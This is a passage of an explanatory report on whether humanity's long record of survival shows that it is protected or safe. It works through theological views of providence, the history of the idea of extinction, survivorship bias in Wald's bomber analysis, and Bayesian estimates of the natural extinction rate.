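# Whether past survival protects humanity: providence, survivorship and independent chances

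## What a record of survival can and cannot mean

Humans have survived ice ages, volcanic eruptions, smallpox, plague, two world wars and a nuclear arms race. Humanity's track record is the length of time it has survived and the hazards it has faced. Many people take comfort from this record and feel that a species that has survived so much will presumably survive whatever comes next. Philosophers, theologians, statisticians and risk analysts have examined that inference, and they disagree about how far it is justified.

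Humanity's record of survival is long. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, take 200,000 years as a cautious figure for the age of *Homo sapiens*. They also note that over 99 per cent of all species that have existed are extinct, and each of those had an unbroken record of survival until it died out.

The nuclear part of the record is especially hard to interpret. According to *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), President Kennedy reportedly once put the chance of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union at "somewhere between one out of three and even". John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to shape early American nuclear strategy, reportedly thought such a war absolutely certain. That it has not happened could mean that both men exaggerated the danger, that Kennedy was about right and the world was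 lucky, or that something intervened.

### The blindfolded walker

A man crosses a road blindfolded twenty times and comes to no harm. Something may be protecting him, such as a guardian angel or a friend at the kerb who holds back the traffic. Or the road may be quiet, so that almost anyone could have done the same, or it may be busy and he has been lucky. Twenty safe crossings may look much the same to an onlooker in all three cases.

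A member of parliament writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes a similar comparison, saying that a person who crosses the road without checking the traffic will probably be fine once, but not if he keeps doing it. That version assumes there is traffic. The blindfolded walker is closer to humanity's position because nobody knows how busy the road is.

People who argue about the walker are often answering different questions without noticing it:

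- Did anything protect him?
- What do twenty safe crossings say about how dangerous the road is?
- What is the chance that he gets hurt on the twenty-first?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. If the road is quiet, he needed no protector. If a friend was holding back the cars, the friend may since have gone home. And if the twenty-first crossing is on a different road, even knowing everything about the old one may not help much.

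It is easy to confuse what safe crossings suggest about the danger of a road with their effect on the next crossing. If a man's chance of injury was one in ten when he first crossed, and nothing about him or the road has changed, it is still one in ten after twenty safe crossings. But an onlooker who did not already know that chance can use the record to revise an estimate of it. The record is some reason to think the man was never in much danger, though it does not make him any safer. These two claims are consistent, but arguments about human survival often treat them as contradictory.

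A record of survival can improve an estimate of a hazard, but it doesn't change the hazard itself. Bostrom gives a real case in which the estimate differed from the facts. Before the first atomic bomb test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, so the objective chance was zero. But nobody could be sure of that beforehand, and Bostrom still counts the test as a risk because people have to decide on the best estimate they have at the time.

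### Existential risk, hazard rate and independence

Bostrom defines an *existential risk* as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Human extinction is the clearest example. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, adds that humanity will eventually die out anyway, if only through the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe is dying out early. A record of survival bears mainly on extinction, because humanity could permanently lose most of its potential and still survive.

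The definition of existential risk excludes most of the famous disasters. Bostrom calls even the worst plagues and wars "mere ripples" from the standpoint of the species, since humanity recovered from them or could have. He thinks there were probably no significant existential risks before the mid-twentieth century, apart from a very large comet or asteroid impact. If he is right, humanity's survival of the Black Death is little evidence that it would survive an existential threat. The length of the record is more informative, because it covers every natural hazard that could have ended the species in that time, including those that nobody has identified.

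The *hazard rate* is the chance of extinction per year or per century, given survival up to then. The cumulative risk is the chance of extinction at any point over a long stretch. A hazard rate of 1 per cent per century gives a cumulative risk of about 63 per cent over a hundred centuries. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that people who calculate the value of reducing existential risk often look at the cumulative risk when they should look at the risk per period. The hazard rate can also change, since a new weapon could raise it and a vaccine could lower it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat it as constant for natural causes, an approximation that works well for a wide variety of species and larger groups in the fossil record.

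Chances are *independent* when the outcome of one trial does not change the probability of the next, as with coin tosses. The walker's crossings would stop being independent if he learned to listen for engines, or if drivers who had nearly hit him began to slow down at that spot. A bad fright might teach him to listen, and an easy crossing might make the next one more dangerous if it led him to walk more slowly.

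### How evidence favours one hypothesis over another

The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the observed evidence. Thomas (2024) explains in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that, by Bayes's theorem, new evidence shifts probability towards the hypotheses that made it more likely, in proportion to how likely they made it.

Suppose a drawer holds two coins, one fair and one weighted to land heads nine times in ten. Somebody takes out a coin without looking, tosses it five times and gets five heads. A fair coin does this about 3 per cent of the time (one half multiplied by itself five times), and the weighted coin about 59 per cent, so the result favours the weighted coin by roughly nineteen to one. Since each coin was equally likely to be picked, the probability that this is the weighted one is now about 95 per cent.

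How probable each coin was before the tosses also matters. If the drawer had held 999 fair coins and a single weighted one, the same five heads would still favour the weighted coin by nineteen to one, but the probability of having picked it would be under 2 per cent. Two people can therefore agree on what the evidence favours and still reach very different conclusions if they started with very different probabilities for each coin. More tosses bring their conclusions closer together. Thomas plots the likelihoods for a coin that has landed heads in 40 per cent of its tosses. They peak at 40 per cent after either 20 or 400 tosses, but the peak is much narrower after 400.

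The same method works for the walker once the three readings have numbers. Suppose a blind crossing ends in injury one time in ten on the busy road, one time in a thousand on the quiet road, and never when a protector is guarding the walker. These figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact size.

| Reading | Chance of twenty safe crossings |
| --- | --- |
| Busy road, no protector | 12% |
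| Quiet road, no protector | 98% |
| Protector who never fails | 100% |

The record favours the quiet road over the busy one by about eight to one. It hardly helps us choose between the quiet road and the protector, since either would make a safe outcome nearly certain. So a record of survival can be strong evidence against a high level of danger while leaving it almost entirely open whether anything was on guard. Anyone who prefers the protector needs other grounds, such as a glimpse of the friend at the kerb.

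Kennedy's estimate of even odds of war gave peace a probability of 50 per cent. A critic who had put the chance of war at one in a hundred would have given peace 99 per cent. The absence of war therefore favours the critic over Kennedy by only about two to one. This is weak evidence, and it would not greatly change the view of anyone who had good reasons to think the danger was high.

### Wald's bombers

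All of this assumes that the evidence is a fair sample. *Survivorship bias* is the error of treating cases that survived as typical of all the cases that began. The standard illustration comes from the Second World War, when Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, studied what could be inferred from the holes in returning bombers about the bombers that did not return.

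*A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980) gives a made-up example in which 400 planes set out and 359 return. The returning planes have 202 hits between them, 78 on the fuselage and only 39 on the engines. Wald compares the hits with the size of each part. The engines make up 27 per cent of the plane's surface, so they should take 27 per cent of the hits if fire lands evenly. They have only 19 per cent of the hits on the returning planes, because the missing engine hits are on the planes that went down. An officer who looked only at the hit counts might put a limited supply of armour on the fuselage instead of the engines.

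From the numbers of planes that returned with no hits, one hit, two hits and so on, Wald worked out that a plane survives an average hit 85 per cent of the time. To find the survival rate for a hit to a particular part, he multiplied that figure by the part's share of the observed hits and divided by its share of the surface. For the engines this gives 0.85 × 0.193 / 0.269, or about 61 per cent, so a hit to the engines brings the plane down 39 per cent of the time. A hit to the fuselage does so 5 per cent of the time.

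The calculation assumes independence, in the sense that earlier hits do not make a plane more likely to be downed by the next one. Wald was estimating the chance that the next hit downs a plane that has survived so far, which is a hazard rate per hit instead of per year.

The popular story, in which the generals want to armour the fuselage and Wald talks them out of it, is partly embellished. When Casselman went back to the memoranda for *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, he found them highly technical, with no advice to the military. He later added a postscript that supports part of the story, because W. Allen Wallis, a colleague of Wald's in the group, had written that the military was inclined to protect the parts where returning planes showed the most hits. Analysts went on to use Wald's method on data from the Korean and Vietnam wars, according to CNA, the American research organisation that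 eventually published the memoranda.

The walker's record is open to the same bias. Suppose a reporter looks for someone who has crossed a road blindfolded twenty times without injury. Even on the busy road, about one in eight people who try this will succeed, so with enough walkers the reporter is bound to find one, and finding him is almost no evidence about the traffic. But if the reporter had chosen the man before his first crossing and then followed him, the same twenty crossings would favour the quiet road by eight to one.

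### When the observer is one of the survivors

Wald had two advantages over researchers who study human extinction. He knew that 400 planes had set out, and therefore that 41 were missing, whereas nobody knows how many intelligent species have ever arisen, here or on other planets, or how many came to an early end. He was also on the ground, so he could have done his calculations whichever planes came back.

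An *observation selection effect* is a distortion in data that arises because some outcomes would have left nobody to observe them. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* contrasts it with ordinary selection effects, which come from the instrument, as when a fishing net can sample only some of the fish. In this literature, "anthropic" reasoning takes observation selection effects into account, and writers use "anthropic shadow" for the past catastrophes that these effects hide.

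The effect applies to the walker if an accident would kill him and he is the one asking the question. If he asks after twenty crossings how dangerous the road is, all twenty will have been safe, whether the road is quiet or busy. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, make the same point about the Earth, that observers can only find themselves in places that have escaped destruction so far. Whether this undermines the inference from survival to safety is disputed, because the walker would probably have died before asking if the road were busy, so his survival may still be evidence that it is quiet.

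### The main positions

Five positions recur in discussions of the record, and some of them are compatible because they answer different questions.

- Believers in Providence, the care of God or of nature or history conceived as purposeful, hold that something steers events away from humanity's end.
- Snyder-Beattie and colleagues hold that the species could hardly have lasted so long if natural hazards posed a high risk each year.
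- Tegmark and Bostrom hold that survivors would find a clean record behind them however frequent the catastrophes, and so cannot infer from it that catastrophes are rare.
- Thomas holds that survival is ordinary evidence, which survivors may use as they would use a run of coin tosses.
- On the remaining view, each year or century is an independent chance, and earlier luck does nothing to improve it.

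## The view that providence will not let humanity end

On this view, God, nature or history steers events away from human extinction, so humanity will survive the next hazard as it survived the earlier ones, however bad the odds look. This is the most comforting interpretation of humanity's past survival. People who hold it rarely infer it from past survival alone. Most start from a divine promise, or from a belief about what a good creator or an orderly nature would allow, and then find that past survival is consistent with it.

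### The promise to Noah

In Genesis, God floods the earth, and only Noah's family and the animals in the ark survive. In *Genesis, Chapter 8*, as published by the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), God resolves never again to "strike down every living being, as I have done", and adds that seedtime and harvest, summer and winter will not cease "All the days of the earth". In the USCCB's *Genesis, Chapter 9*, he makes a covenant with Noah, Noah's descendants and every animal from the ark, promising that no flood will ever again destroy all creatures. The rainbow is the sign of this promise.

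Oddly, the reason God gives for his resolve is that the desires of the human heart are evil from youth. So the promise does not depend on good behaviour, which gives a believer some reason to think that people cannot forfeit it through wickedness.

Its wording leaves gaps, though. The covenant rules out only destruction by flood. The earlier resolution is broader, but "as I have done" may limit it to the same method, and "all the days of the earth" leaves open how long the earth will last. A disease that killed every human being but spared other animals would not obviously break either promise, since both concern the destruction of all living things. God also promises only what he himself will not do, and does not promise to stop people from destroying one another. Shortly before the covenant he sets the penalty for murder, so he evidently expects killing to continue.

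Rabbis argued about the reach of the promise long ago. Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, has the relevant passage of the Talmud, the great compilation of rabbinic law and debate. Rabbi Elazar HaModa'i tells how the kings of the world heard a tremendous noise and ran to the prophet Balaam, afraid that another flood was coming. Balaam told them that God had sworn not to send one. The kings answered that God had sworn off water and might still send fire, and they quoted Isaiah in support. Balaam replied that the oath covered the destruction of "all flesh" by any means. (The noise turned out to be God giving the Torah to Israel.)

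Balaam reads the last words of Genesis 9:15 broadly by separating them from the flood, the subject of the rest of the verse. Even on this reading, the oath binds only God. The second letter of Peter, in the New Testament, is closer to the kings' view, since in it water destroyed the old world and God is keeping the present heavens and earth for fire.

### Aquinas and Leibniz

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian whose work became central to Catholic thought, distinguished God's plan from the way God carries it out. In the *Summa Theologiae* he held that the plan covers every detail, but God carries it out largely through created things. Aquinas thought God does this out of generosity, because it gives creatures the dignity of being causes. A harvest then comes from God and also from the rain and the farmer. If God protects humanity in this way, the protection will take the form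 of working immune systems, few large asteroid impacts and people who stay calm in a crisis. A scientist who traced the causes of human survival would find no gaps, so the doctrine is easy to combine with science but very hard to test.

Aquinas thought that God provides for the survival of species, but he did not expect human generations to continue for ever. He wrote that God does not fix the number of oxen or flies for its own sake, but produces as many as the species needs to keep going. He also thought that providence permits harm to particular things for the good of the whole, as a lion could not live if no other animal died. In *On the Power of God* he argued that the motion of the heavens, on which he thought reproduction depended, would stop once the number of the elect was complete. God would then be ending this form of life deliberately, because humanity had fulfilled its purpose.

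Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz systematically defended providence in the *Theodicy* (1710). He argued that God knows every possible world and, being perfectly good and powerful, would create the best one, so the actual world is the best possible. But the best possible world need not be the best for humans. Leibniz was sure that God values a man more than a lion, but not that God would prefer a single man to the whole lion species. In the *Monadology*, he expected this globe to be destroyed and repaired by natural means whenever the just government of minds required it.

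The best possible world could be one in which humanity ends soon. A follower of Leibniz who learned that it was about to end would conclude that a longer human history would have made the world worse. Since the doctrine fits extinction as well as survival, survival cannot be evidence for it. Alexander Pope's *Essay on Man* (1733) describes a God who watches with equal eye "now a bubble burst, and now a world". The podcast Hear This Idea quotes this line in its notes to an interview, *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*. Pope, like Leibniz, promises that whatever happens will be just, which is different from the much more specific claim that God would never let humanity end.

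### Nature lets no kind vanish

The claim that humanity cannot end for good has a long secular history. According to the *principle of plenitude*, which the historian Arthur Lovejoy named in 1936, a complete universe contains every kind of thing that could exist. If a kind disappeared for good, the universe would be incomplete. Humans are a kind, so on this view they either cannot vanish or must come back if they do.

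Moynihan's *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020) traces how people gave up this idea. In his account, people before about 1600 believed that everything valuable was indestructible, because whatever nature lost would return in time. From 1600 to 1800, they accepted that planets and suns could be destroyed, but assumed that the universe was full of other inhabited worlds, so the loss of one hardly mattered. Many people accepted human extinction as possible and irreversible only after 1800, and it became a matter for policy only because of nuclear weapons.

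Moynihan distinguishes extinction from apocalypse. An apocalypse has a moral point, and some form of mind or value survives it. After an extinction, the physical universe continues without us and without purpose. He concludes that the idea of human extinction "did not, and could not, exist until a few centuries ago".

The older texts bear out the general picture, but not every detail:

- Moynihan has Plato describing cataclysms that wiped away earlier humanities. In the *Timaeus*, an Egyptian priest does speak of many destructions of mankind, but each leaves survivors, such as the herdsmen who live in the mountains above the floods. What these people lose is their writing and their memory of the past.
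- Aristotle did write that almost everything has been found out already. He was arguing against Plato's proposal to hold property in common, on the ground that somebody would have discovered so good an arrangement before. That this kept people from thinking about unprecedented dangers is Moynihan's inference. Hear This Idea also attaches the words "infinitely often" to a passage of the *Metaphysics* about lost arts and sciences, when they come from the *Meteorology*, where Aristotle is discussing the return of opinions.
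- Lucretius is the hardest case for Moynihan, who holds that in ancient accounts the end of the world always has some moral significance. In *On the Nature of Things*, land, sea and sky will collapse in a single day because atoms come apart, and the gods have nothing to do with it. Lucretius did think that atoms would go on forming other worlds. So he had the idea of a meaningless end, and lacked the idea of a permanent one.

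Moynihan's timeline also includes dissenters. Robert Hooke and Edmond Halley argued in the 1680s that geological upheavals had killed off whole species. A character in Montesquieu's *Persian Letters* (1721) thinks the world is losing people so fast that it will be a desert in ten centuries. In the 1770s Baron d'Holbach wrote that if the Earth were destroyed, our species would disappear with it irreversibly. The phrase "could not exist" is therefore too strong, and the phases are best read as what most educated people assumed.

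That assumption could persist despite much criticism. Moynihan credits Immanuel Kant with showing, in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), how moral wishes, including the wish that valuable things be indestructible, distort theories of the world. Yet Hear This Idea points out that in the same book Kant said he would bet everything he owned that at least one of the planets we can see is inhabited.

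### Jefferson's mammoth and Cuvier's elephants

Fossils tested the principle of plenitude. John Ray, a seventeenth-century English naturalist, saw that many fossils matched no known species. He insisted that the animals must still be living in unexplored parts of the world.

Thomas Jefferson took the same view a century later. In *Notes on the State of Virginia* (1785) he included the mammoth in his list of American animals, though nobody had seen one alive, and suggested that it might still roam the unexplored north and west. He wrote that nature had never formed "any link in her great work so weak as to be broken". In 1797 he described bones from a Virginian cave that belonged to a huge clawed ground sloth. He mistook it for a giant cat and argued that it probably still existed. He reasoned that if one link in nature's chain could be lost, another might be lost, and then another, until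 the whole system vanished piece by piece.

This argument rejects a conclusion because of how bad it would be. Jefferson had no sighting of a living mammoth, but he was convinced that if nature could lose one species, none would be secure, and he took that as a reason to think that it had lost none. He was right that one loss would mean no species was secure, but nature had in fact lost species.

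In 1796 Georges Cuvier, a young anatomist in Paris, compared the teeth and jaws of elephants. He showed that Indian and African elephants are separate species, and that the Siberian mammoth differs from both at least as much as they differ from each other. This ruled out the usual explanation that floods or ancient armies had carried ordinary elephants north. Mammoths might still have been alive somewhere undiscovered, but for such large animals that became less likely with every expedition. Cuvier thought that some catastrophe had destroyed an earlier world. By 1800, according to Moynihan, he had identified 23 extinct species.

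A single extinct species refutes the rule that nature never lets a kind disappear. Humans might still be an exception, but anyone who thinks so needs a reason that applies to humans in particular. Such a reason became harder to find in 1863, when William King proposed that bones from the Neander valley in Germany belonged to an extinct species of our own genus, the first such species anyone recognised.

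By 1823 Jefferson had changed his mind about extinction, and he wrote to John Adams that some races of animals had died out. Without a "restoring power", he argued, everything might go the same way, one thing after another, until only chaos was left. He offered this as evidence for a God who keeps the universe in order. He had earlier used the belief that nothing dies out to support the same confidence in the universe as a whole.

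### Peace and progress

Other secular guarantees were claims about history. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant argued that nature guarantees lasting peace through people's quarrels and greed, whether or not they want it. War drives people into every habitable region of the Earth. The threat from neighbours then forces each group to form a state, which requires no virtue, since even a nation of devils could do it if they were intelligent. Finally, trade gives states a selfish interest in not fighting.

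Kant thought this guarantee was not certain enough to predict the future, but he said it was enough to make working for peace a duty, because it showed that the goal was not a fantasy. In the same essay he warned that a war of extermination would bring perpetual peace only over the graveyard of the human race, which conflicts with citing him as proof that humanity will survive.

Charles Darwin came closer to inferring safety from a record of survival. Near the end of *On the Origin of Species* (1859), he reasoned that all living things descend from much older ones, so the chain of generations has never broken and no cataclysm has ever desolated the whole world. He therefore expected "a secure future of equally inappreciable length" for life as a whole, but on the same page he judged that very few living species would leave any descendants in the distant future.

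His readers often missed that distinction. Moynihan thinks the progressive tendency in early evolutionary theory made people confident of endless improvement, so fear of degeneration replaced fear of extinction. In his essay *The Extinction of Man*, the novelist H. G. Wells blamed "excessive egotism" for people's habit of finding human extinction incredible.

Harper (2021), in *Elites Against Extinction*, a hostile review of Moynihan's book, complicates this story. British eugenicists of the early twentieth century treated extinction and degeneration as a single fear. The physician Caleb Saleeby declared in 1909 that "eugenics is going to save the world", and the biologist Julian Huxley warned in 1936 that humanity would gradually destroy itself without eugenics. Harper complains that the word "eugenics" never appears in the book, and calls its optimism "wildly Panglossian", after the tutor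 who parodies Leibniz in Voltaire's *Candide*. His examples show a conditional faith in progress, in which science would protect the species only if people let scientists decide who should have children.

*The Survival of Humanity*, a post on Scientific American's former blog network, groups "God will provide", "the free market will provide" and "nature will provide" as blinders that lead people to ignore global risks. The post is not based on a survey, so it does not show how many people think this way. But it is right to group the three, because each names a provider and assumes that the provider's help is unlimited.

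### Yudkowsky's universe without a referee

*Beyond the Reach of God*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the website Read the Sequences, is the best-known attack on beliefs of this kind. Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family and lost his faith early. He wrote the essay after concluding that he had still believed, long after becoming an atheist, that everything would be all right in the end. The belief lasted partly because he had never stated it to himself.

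Yudkowsky starts with the God of his childhood. This God did not fetch lemonade from the refrigerator, but there was a limit to what he would allow. Similarly, loving parents may let a toddler struggle with a task, but they will pull the child out of the path of a car. For Yudkowsky, the clearest example of something this God would not allow was true death, the annihilation of a mind.

Next he imagines someone trying to get out of God's reach by building a simulated universe. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells in which a cell with three live neighbours is alive at the next step, a cell with two stays as it is, and any other cell is dead. The rules are simple, but a large enough grid can carry out any computation, so it could in principle contain thinking beings. If someone ran such a program and the beings in it suffered horribly, God could still intervene by altering the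 computer's transistors.

Yudkowsky then supposes that nobody runs the program, and that someone only asks what would follow mathematically from a given starting pattern and the rules. God cannot change the answer to that, any more than he can make seven an even number. In this world, each step follows only from the previous one. Its inhabitants catch diseases because viruses happened to evolve. A Genghis Khan murders a million people and dies happy, if that is what the rules produce, and his victims' innocence makes no difference because it is not part of the rules. Yudkowsky asks whether this world resembles ours.

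He compares the two universes so that readers can notice which of their thoughts belong in the one with God. Many atheists, he argues, still think as though certain things are not allowed. His main example is the insistence that the Second World War would have happened much as it did even if Hitler had become an architect. He suspects that people believe this mostly because it seems disproportionate for millions of lives to depend on one man's career. He also lists things that secular people trust never to lead to real disaster, including democracy, technology and positive-sum games (dealings from which everyone gains). He too once thought human extinction was not allowed.

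"Yet who prohibits?" he asks. In a universe with God, the answer is God. Without God, some physical process has to prevent the disaster, and anyone who relies on that process should be able to say what it is. In his view, someone who cannot picture even one lawful universe in which the disaster happens is not yet ready to argue about its probability.

The essay works much better against atheists than against believers. A theist can accept everything in the thought experiment and deny that we live in such a universe, and Yudkowsky offers little to change that person's mind beyond that universe's resemblance to ours. He also dismisses some of the secular cases too quickly. A historian who thinks that German resentment and economic collapse made a war likely under almost any leader is making a claim about causes, and it may be correct. The same goes for someone who trusts democracies because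 voters can remove a government that harms them. His question is a fair challenge to confidence that goes further than the mechanism behind it. Elections, for example, are a reason to expect fewer famines but not fewer asteroid impacts.

### What believers reply

Many religious thinkers reject the idea that God will ensure that humanity survives. Stefan Riedener, a philosopher at Zurich, makes the most detailed case against it in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (2021). He takes up the objection that Christians need not worry about extinction because God won't let it happen, or will let it happen only for the best.

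Riedener compares the risk of extinction with road safety. A Christian may believe that every accident accords with God's will, and may find some serenity in that. But Christians stop at red lights and check their brakes as carefully as everyone else. Trusting that all will be well in some ultimate sense is different from expecting no accidents, and only that expectation would be a reason to drive carelessly. Riedener sees no reason to treat the risk of extinction differently.

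One possible reason for this view is that humanity is special, since God made humans in his own image and Christ's redemption of mankind might seem futile if everybody died two thousand years later. Riedener replies that God has evidently permitted all the misery in history, so he might permit human extinction too. That misery includes the genocides of the twentieth century and epidemics such as the Black Death, which Moynihan says killed up to 200 million people, including some 60 per cent of Europe's population. A believer who accepts that God allowed these events can hardly be confident that he would prevent extinction.

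This reply has less force against someone who thinks that God draws the line exactly at extinction. A parent may let a child fall off a bicycle many times and still never let the child drown. Riedener's further point, that scripture foretells an end, is a more direct reply to that view. He cites chapter 20 of Revelation, in which the nations gather for battle just before earth and heaven disappear, and reads it as a sign that humans might well exterminate themselves. The text does not quite support this, because fire from heaven destroys the armies before they can destroy anybody else, and a last judgement and a new earth follow, which makes this an apocalypse in Moynihan's terms. The passage is still a difficulty for anyone who expects human life on this planet to go on indefinitely, as is the Qur'an's statement that everyone on earth will perish (55:26).

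A foretold end can even be reassuring. If certain events must come before the last day and have not yet happened, a believer might conclude that humanity is safe until they do.

Riedener then argues that, on Aquinas's principles, Christians have a strict duty to reduce the risk of humanity destroying itself. Aquinas held that natural law directs humans to preserve their species, though this duty falls on humanity as a whole, so individuals may be celibate. He also held that decisions over life and death belong to God, so a species that wiped itself out with weapons it could not control would be guilty of pride on an enormous scale. He thought humans were the most valuable part of the physical creation because they are the only bodily creatures able to know God. Lack of intent would not excuse the destruction, since Aquinas regarded a person who kills by accident, without having taken due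 care, as in a sense guilty of voluntary homicide. Riedener concludes that generosity elsewhere cannot make up for neglecting this duty.

He builds this case from what Aquinas wrote about other subjects, and he admits that Aquinas had no concept of expected value, which seems necessary for judging small chances of enormous harm. He says less about natural hazards, but he thinks it would presumably be a kind of pride to assume that no asteroid could ever wipe us out, a remark that bears directly on the inference from survival.

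Riedener reports that the Christian philosopher Dominic Roser sees in Christianity a reason to give up some control over the future. Riedener finds this position unstable because, he argues, God's existence either leaves the need for caution unchanged or removes it entirely. He cannot see why a believer should check the brakes half as often as an atheist. But a middle position is coherent, because someone who thinks there is an even chance that God will step in at the last moment has, by ordinary reasoning, about half as much to gain from each precaution. Aquinas offers a better defence of precaution. If God protects people through ordinary causes, the brakes and the driver's habit of checking them may be the means God uses, so a driver who relies on providence instead of checking may be removing part of that protection.

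*A Theologian's Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk*, by a Catholic author, similarly draws on scripture and the early Church Fathers to argue that Christians should cooperate in safeguarding humanity's future. How belief in God affects what people do about danger is an empirical question, and this report discusses studies of it later, with the evidence on carelessness.

### How much survival says about a protector

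Someone might argue from the record alone, without scripture or theology, that humanity has survived everything so far, so something must be looking after it. None of the authors above puts numbers on this inference, so the calculations that follow are not theirs.

If a protector never fails, the probability that humanity survives is 1. The rival hypothesis is that nothing protects humanity and natural hazards are rare. One upper limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate for the natural extinction rate is 1 in 870,000 a year. At that rate, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is (1 − 1/870,000) raised to the power 200,000, or about 0.79. Humanity's survival so far is therefore about 1.26 times as probable with a protector as under the rival hypothesis at this rate.

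This should raise a person's confidence in such a protector only slightly. Someone who thought beforehand that there was a 10 per cent chance of one should now put it at 12 per cent, and someone who gave it even odds should now put it at 56 per cent.

The result depends heavily on how dangerous the unprotected world is supposed to be:

| Yearly hazard without a protector | Chance of surviving 200,000 years | How far survival favours the protector |
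| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 2 in a billion | nearly 500 million to one |
| 1 in 100,000 | 14% | about 7 to one |
| 1 in 870,000 | 79% | about 1.26 to one |
| 1 in 10 million | 98% | about 1.02 to one |

The top row shows why the argument feels persuasive. People who picture the past as a series of narrow escapes are comparing a protector with a very dangerous world, and the record of survival is overwhelming evidence for the protector in that comparison. But it is almost equally strong evidence for a low hazard with no protector, as with the blindfolded walker and the quiet road.

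A believer could object that nobody had good reason to expect such a low hazard. Suppose that, before looking at the record, he thinks an unprotected world has only a 1 per cent chance of a hazard as low as 1 in 870,000, and a 99 per cent chance of one of 1 in 10,000. Survival in an unprotected world then has a probability of only about 0.008, and the record favours the protector by roughly 126 to one. The objection is fair, and it shows that the factor of 1.26 does not apply to everybody. But the believer now has to show that natural hazards should be frequent if nobody is preventing them, which astronomers and geologists can check by counting craters and dating eruptions. If the hazards are rare for ordinary physical reasons, the protector's advantage mostly disappears.

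The same 200,000 years also contain plague, famine and slaughter, and there may have been few humans left alive after the Toba supervolcano erupted more than 70,000 years ago, though scientists disagree about this. A protector who prevents all great suffering would have produced a very different history, so the hypothesis must be that he tolerates almost anything short of extinction. That hypothesis still gives survival a probability of 1, but only because it has been narrowed to predict survival and nothing else, and someone who started out believing in a loving God may not recognise him in this protector.

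A reader who accepts all this and concludes that something has protected humanity still knows nothing about the future. Humanity was certain to survive these 200,000 years if it is protected for ever, if it was protected only until now, or if it is protected from natural hazards but not from its own weapons. The record supports all three hypotheses equally, and will do so for as long as humanity survives, because they differ only about what has not happened yet. Choosing between them requires some knowledge of the protector's intentions. Aquinas thought he had that knowledge. He believed that the protection lasts until the number of the elect is complete, and that only God knows that number.

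## The view that long survival shows natural risk to be low

If natural hazards seldom threaten a whole species, humanity's survival can be explained without a protector. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make the strongest non-religious case for this view. They calculate how high the natural extinction rate could be before a species as old as ours would be unlikely to have survived.

Estimating natural extinction risk from how long *Homo sapiens* has survived avoids the problems with more obvious methods. Nobody can count past extinctions of the species, because there are none. Adding up the risks from asteroids, eruptions and other natural hazards requires a probability for each, and it leaves out any hazard nobody has thought of.

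### From a survival time to a ceiling on the risk

Suppose the chance of extinction, μ, is the same every year. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − μ, and the chance of surviving t years in a row is (1 − μ)^t. When μ is small, this is almost exactly e^(−μt), where e is about 2.718. If μ is 1 in 100,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is about e^(−2), or 14 per cent, as in the earlier table.

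Since humanity has survived for t years, e^(−μt) is also the likelihood of each possible rate μ. It is highest when μ is zero and falls steadily as μ rises. The survival record can therefore put an upper limit on the natural risk, but it can't show that the risk is above any given level.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a ceiling on the rate by choosing a very low likelihood and working out which rate would produce it. If the likelihood, e^(−μt), is one in a million, μt is 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million. Dividing that by 200,000 years gives a rate of 0.000069, or just under 1 in 14,000 a year. If the likelihood is one in ten, μt is 2.3 and the rate is about 1 in 87,000 a year.

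The estimate of natural risk also depends on when the record starts. Anatomically modern fossils from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old. Fossils discovered later in Morocco are about 315,000 years old, though their braincase may be more primitive. One could also count from the split between our ancestors and the Neanderthals, or from the origin of the genus *Homo*.

| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly rate with a relative likelihood of one in ten | Yearly rate with a relative likelihood of one in a million |
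| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

An annual extinction risk of 1 in 14,000 comes to about 0.7 per cent over a century, which is not negligible. An annual risk of 1 in 87,000 comes to about 0.1 per cent, and 1 in 870,000 to about 0.01 per cent.

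The bottom row needs some caution because the genus outlived several of its own species, including the Neanderthals. Its two million years of survival put an upper limit on the risk to *Homo sapiens* only if our earlier ancestors faced much the same risk as we do.

Even if the rate varied, the same calculation gives the same upper limit on its average over the period.

### What "relative likelihood" means

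Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compare the likelihood of survival at each rate in the table with that at a very low baseline rate, 1 in 100 million a year. At the baseline rate, a species has a 99.8 per cent chance of lasting 200,000 years. The relative likelihood of one in ten for a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year means that humanity's survival was one-tenth as likely at that rate as at the baseline.

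The chance that the true rate is 1 in 87,000 or higher is not necessarily 10 per cent, because it depends, as with the coins in the drawer, on what a person thought beforehand. Someone who began by treating every possible rate as equally probable would arrive at exactly 10 per cent.

The paper describes the yearly risk as "likely" below 1 in 87,000 and "almost guaranteed" to be below 1 in 14,000. The first claim holds only for people who had no strong reason to expect a high rate. The second is much more robust, because only an extreme prior opinion could outweigh a factor of a million.

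### If it takes a long time to produce a scientist

An observation selection effect could make this upper limit on natural risk unreliable. If humans take 200,000 years to learn to date fossils, anyone who dates fossils will find that humanity has survived at least that long, however frequent natural hazards are.

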